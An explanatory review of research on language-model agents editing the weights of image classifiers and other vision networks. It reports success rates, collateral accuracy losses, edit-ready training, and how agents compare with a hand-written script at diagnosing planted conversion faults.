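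The study covers more than 2,600 scored edits by five language models. The edited networks were trained on four datasets: Waterbirds, CIFAR-100 (small photographs in 100 fine classes, grouped into 20 broad ones), Entity-30 (30 broad classes from ImageNet) and PACS (photographs, paintings, cartoons and sketches). On Waterbirds, the agents had to move a species to the other class. Their scores can't be compared with those for last-layer retraining, where the goal is to stop the network from relying on backgrounds.

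On ordinarily trained networks, the mean net score (success rate minus side-effect rate) was 0.63 for Astra and 0.60 for Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. These scores look good, but the side effects apply to far more images than the successes do. For the two kinds of request that correct errors, Opus's results on ordinary networks were:

| Request and network | Target errors corrected | Correct predictions broken elsewhere | Change in overall accuracy |
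|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ResNet-18 | 61% | 1.4% | −0.8 points |
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ViT-B/16 | 62% | 0.4% | −0.2 |
| Entity-30 confusion, ResNet-50 | 45% | 1.4% | −1.0 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-18 | 78% | 5.7% | −3.4 |
| PACS sketches, ViT-B/16 | 88% | 7.0% | −4.1 |

Accuracy fell in every row, so on average these edits caused more mistakes than they fixed. On the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-100, a loss of 0.8 points means 80 extra mistakes.

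The accuracy figures for moving a concept are harder to interpret, because Ropinski and Kranz measured accuracy against the old labels, so every successfully moved image counts as an error. On CIFAR-100 this explains only a small part of the loss. The moved concept makes up 1% of the test images, and Opus moved 71% of those on the ordinary ResNet-18, so the old labels account for at most 0.7 points of the 2.8-point drop in accuracy.

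### The first edit does most of the work and most of the damage

The agents could have changed any layer, but they nearly always chose the last one. Astra changed its weights in 291 of 292 attempts and Opus in 296 of 308. Opus's change was typically rank-one, like the snow edit, and affected only the weights of the old class and the new one. It picked out a few dozen features that were stronger in the example images than in the reference images, then made them count towards the new class and against the old one:

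new class's weights = old weights + β × d

old class's weights = old weights − β × d

Here d marks the chosen features and β sets the size of the step.

Suppose an agent has to make a network label mallards as land birds. One feature averages 3 for mallards and 1 for other water birds, and the "water bird" score currently exceeds the "land bird" score by 4 on the mallard pictures. For "land bird" to lead by 1, the difference between the scores has to change by 5. If d selects only that feature, the change is 2 × β × 3, so β is 0.83. But the difference also changes by 2 × 0.83 × 1 = 1.67 for other water birds, so the network will also label them as land birds if their "water bird" lead was less than 1.67.

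Ropinski and Kranz rebuilt the network after every edit to track the results. For both agents, the first edit accounted for most of the final net score. It also caused most of the loss in overall accuracy, about 10 points for Opus and 5 to 10 for Astra. Later edits recovered much of this loss, but accuracy still ended 3 to 4 points below the unedited network's.

The repairs lowered Astra's average net score on ordinary networks from 0.69 after the first edit to 0.63 at the end, because reducing the side effects meant losing some successes. That was probably still worthwhile. Opus's score dropped to between 0.50 and 0.58 during the repairs before it recovered.

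Allowing more edits didn't remove the remaining damage. In a test on Waterbirds, Opus did about as well with a limit of four edits as with eight or twelve, and somewhat worse with only one. Weaker language models were worse at repairing the damage. Gemma-4-26B left the weights unchanged in more than half of its attempts, and on average its edits still lowered accuracy by 10 to 18 points. *WeightBench* (2026), another test of weight-space programming, likewise concludes that language models lack the precision to patch networks without severe collateral damage.

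### Training a network to be edited

One way to reduce the damage is to prepare the network before anyone needs to edit it. Sinitsin, Plokhotnyuk and colleagues (2020), in *Editable Neural Networks*, proposed a form of training that rehearses edits:

1. Take a training image and give it a new label at random.
2. Make up to ten small gradient steps, stopping once the network predicts that label.
3. Measure whether the edit worked and how much it changed the network's predictions on other images.
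4. Adjust the original weights so that such edits work better and change less, then discard the edited copy.

The training minimises a sum of three terms:

ordinary training loss + c₁ × shortfall of the edit + c₂ × change in other predictions

The shortfall is zero if the new label scores highest. Otherwise, it is the log score of the highest-scoring class minus that of the new label. Because the edit consists of ordinary gradient steps, the training algorithm can calculate how each original weight affects the result after the edit.

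On CIFAR-10, a single edit to an ordinary network changed its error rate by 1.77 percentage points on average. Preparing the network beforehand reduced this change to 0.86 points and left the error rate before editing at 6.3%. A larger c₂ reduced the average change by another 0.2 points, to 0.65, but raised the error rate before editing by almost 0.9 points, to 7.2%, so it makes sense only for someone who expects to make several edits.

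Retraining a large network for this purpose would take a lot of computation, so Sinitsin and colleagues also fine-tuned existing ImageNet networks, which took less than two days on one graphics card. They then corrected hard photographs one at a time. Correcting a single photograph changed an unprepared network's error rate by an average of 4.54 percentage points, equivalent to about 2,270 of the 50,000 test images. Training the network only to reproduce its original predictions, without rehearsing edits, reduced this average change to 1.62 points. The best preparation reduced it to 0.146 points, or about 73 images.

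Even 73 extra mistakes is a lot for correcting one photograph, unless the correction also applies to similar photographs. After an edit, the network gave the new label to versions of the most similar test image about 86% of the time. This counts as generalisation only when that image shows the same kind of object as the corrected photograph, and Sinitsin and colleagues don't report how often that was the case.

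Preparing a network for editing has other drawbacks. Mitchell, Lin and colleagues (2021), in *Fast Model Editing at Scale*, point out that it changes the base network, so the prepared version may predict differently from the original. It also needs a lot of memory, and developers must repeat it for every new network. *Editable Graph Neural Network for Node Classifications* (2023) found that it significantly reduced the performance of networks that classify the nodes of a graph.

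### Rehearsing the agent's kind of edit

Ropinski and Kranz adapted the idea to language-model agents. Instead of gradient steps, their method, Edit-Ready Training, rehearses the last-layer edits that Opus made in a small preliminary study. In each rehearsal, the method picks a concept and a new class, then compares the average features of four images of the concept with those of the reference images. It builds d from the difference, either by selecting the eight features that stand out most or by using the whole difference as a direction. It calculates β as in the mallard example, so that the new class leads by 1 on average.

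The method then tests the temporary edit on images that it didn't use to make it:

loss = ordinary training loss + λ₁ × error on four new images of the concept + λ₂ × change in predictions on the reference images

Training adjusts every layer to reduce this loss and discards the temporary edit. The aim is to give each concept a few distinctive features that an agent can use. If training lowered the mallard feature from 1 to 0.1 for other water birds, the same edit would shift them by only 0.17 instead of 1.67. For Waterbirds and CIFAR-100, Ropinski and Kranz made no temporary edits during training to the concepts that agents would later edit, so a high score on those datasets isn't simply the result of training on that particular edit.

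The mean net score rose from 0.63 to 0.74 for Astra and from 0.60 to 0.72 for Opus:

| Request and network | Astra, ordinary | Astra, prepared | Opus, ordinary | Opus, prepared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Move a bird species, ResNet-18 | 0.40 | 0.63 | 0.41 | 0.63 |
| Move a bird species, ViT-B/16 | 0.50 | 0.74 | 0.33 | 0.76 |
| Move a CIFAR-100 class, ResNet-18 | 0.64 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.67 |
| Move a CIFAR-100 class, ViT-B/16 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.86 |
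| CIFAR-100 confusion, ResNet-18 | 0.60 | 0.65 | 0.59 | 0.61 |
| CIFAR-100 confusion, ViT-B/16 | 0.67 | 0.75 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| Entity-30 confusion, ResNet-50 | 0.46 | 0.79 | 0.44 | 0.74 |
| PACS sketches, ResNet-18 | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.72 | 0.70 |
| PACS sketches, ViT-B/16 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.80 |

Preparation produced large gains on Waterbirds and Entity-30, where agents did badly on ordinary networks. It hardly helped on PACS or when Opus moved CIFAR-100 classes, and it brought no reliable gain for the three weaker language models. The older gradient-based preparation, which Ropinski and Kranz adapted to edit only the last layer, reached 0.71 with Astra and 0.68 with Opus. Most comparisons used 8 to 16 pairs of edits, so the difference between the two preparation methods could be due to chance.

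Some drawbacks of preparation also don't show in the net score. On Entity-30, preparation helped Opus correct 77% of the target errors instead of 45%, but the share of correct predictions it broke elsewhere rose from 1.4% to 3.2%. Overall accuracy fell by 2.4 points instead of 1.0. On PACS with ViT-B/16, the two networks have almost the same net score, but the prepared one fell from 85.0% to 78.4% accuracy, while the ordinary one fell from 90.0% to 85.9%. On Waterbirds, however, the prepared ViT-B/16 started so much more accurate (93.2% against 87.5%) that it stayed ahead even though its edits did more damage.

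Ropinski and Kranz suggest trying a few edits on the ordinary network first, because preparation helps most where those edits go badly. This is sensible advice for a developer who can still retrain the network, but a college using a vendor's dropout predictor can't retrain it.

### When nobody says what is wrong

In all of these tests, a person had already decided what to change. Li, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does a Weight-Editing Agent Help?*, asked whether an agent could find the fault itself. They gave vision models faults that can occur when engineers move a model to a new system. Some affected the images, such as reversed colour channels. Others affected the stored weights, such as filters flipped back to front, or how the outputs were read, such as class numbers shifted by one.

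The agent, again Claude Opus 5.5, received a model's weights and some labelled and unlabelled images, and could run the model up to 50 times. It had to decide whether anything was wrong, explain any fault and write an edit to undo it. A repair counted as successful if it recovered at least 80% of the lost performance. Besides classifiers, the study included segmentation models, which label every pixel, and a detection model, which draws boxes around objects.

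| Models | Faulty ones repaired | Faulty ones declared sound | Sound ones edited |
|---|---|---|---|
| Classifiers, agent told of a fault | 41 of 42 | 1 | – |
| Classifiers, agent not told | 26 of 48 | 8 | 0 of 12 |
| Segmentation, not told | 49 of 57 | 0 | 0 of 6 |
| Detection, not told | 7 of 15 | 3 | 0 of 3 |
| Total | 123 of 162 | 12 | 0 of 21 |

The total slightly overstates the agent's ability, because the first-round instructions said that a fault existed. Without that round, it repaired 82 of 120. The rate drops to just over half for classifiers alone, but Li and colleagues had made those faults harder. Some lowered accuracy by only a point or two, and some models had two faults at once.

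The agent left all 21 sound models alone, which is encouraging because fine-tuning every weight of a sound classifier on the same labelled images lowered its accuracy by 1.9 to 13 points. But 21 is a small sample, and an agent that wrongly edited 13% of sound models would still have about a one-in-twenty chance of leaving all 21 alone.

Once the agent understood a fault, undoing it was usually simple. Suppose a unit in the first layer computes w × x + b from a pixel x between 0 and 1, but the new system sends 1 − x, as in a photographic negative. Changing the weight to −w and the constant to b + w restores the original result:

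−w × (1 − x) + b + w = w × x + b

When the agent's diagnosis was right, the repair succeeded in 115 of 124 cases. When the diagnosis was wrong, it failed in all 13.

The agent found faults more easily in models that store a record of normal behaviour. A ResNet-50 stores the average and variance of each feature during training. The agent could compare these with the values on new images, layer by layer, and look for the fault at the first layer where they differed. ViT-B/16 stores no such record, but when Li and colleagues supplied one, the agent repaired 8 of 12 faulty copies and missed none. Without it, the agent repaired 4 and missed 4.

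The agent may also have succeeded because it already knew what these public models look like. Ahmed (2026), in *Can an LLM Actually Reason and Program about Neural Network's Weights*, found that the same language model relies partly on its expectations about familiar datasets when it reads weights without running the network. He warns that a successful edit may come from search instead of understanding. To check for this prior knowledge, Li and colleagues repeated part of the test on a segmentation model they had fine-tuned privately and whose internal features they had shuffled. The agent repaired 8 of 9 faulty copies, so it wasn't just remembering the published weights, though it may still have used general knowledge of such networks.

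### Would a script do as well?

After the main tests, Li and colleagues wrote a script using everything they had learned from the faults and the agent's solutions. It looks for suspicious layers, tries a fixed list of repairs and keeps any that improve the results on both halves of the labelled images. On 48 faulty segmentation and detection models, the script repaired 30 and the agent 33. The script also made no changes to the sound models, and it found six flipped layers in a detection model that the agent had failed to locate in 36 runs of the model.

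Li and colleagues then invented five new kinds of fault, such as filters shifted by one position, and tested three segmentation models with each. The agent repaired all 15 cases and the script repaired 4. This comparison favours the agent, because the researchers chose faults that they knew the script didn't cover. Five more entries in the script's list would have fixed them. The agent's advantage is that nobody had to think of those entries beforehand. The script was never run on classifiers, so we don't know how it compares with the agent there.

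Two replies to Takehi and colleagues make a similar point about the language model that kept repeating itself, which Astra had spent about eight hours editing. *Can a Linear Program Do Weight-Space Programming?* (Barry, 2026) reports the same result from solving a couple of linear programs, the kind of problem used in provable repair. Each took about a minute, and the edit changed an eighth as many weights. *A closer look at “Sparks of Weight-Space Programming”* (Wang, Hsu and colleagues, 2026) shows that Astra's edit is a special case of activation steering, an existing technique that pushes a model's activations in a fixed direction. But Barry and Wang's team both started from Astra's solution, much as the people who wrote the script started from the agent's.

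A script is better for known faults because it is faster and gives the same answer every time. An agent seems most useful for identifying a new fault, and an engineer can then add a check for it to the script. If the original model is still available, comparing it with the faulty copy is simpler than using either a script or an agent.

### Broken models and biased ones

Li and colleagues planted conversion and input faults rather than biases learned from data, so their results are more informative about diagnosis than about fairness. The nearest equivalent to a fairness test in either study is the request to fix poor performance on a subgroup of PACS, but that subgroup consists of sketches, and a person had already identified it.

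A learned bias is harder to diagnose because there is no sound original to restore. For example, a skin-lesion classifier may treat coloured patches as a sign of a benign lesion. Its stored averages come from training images with the same patches, so comparing them with new images of the same kind would reveal nothing unusual. Under the scoring used for conversion faults, an agent would be marked correct for leaving this classifier alone, and successful for repairing a damaged copy so that it relied on patches again.
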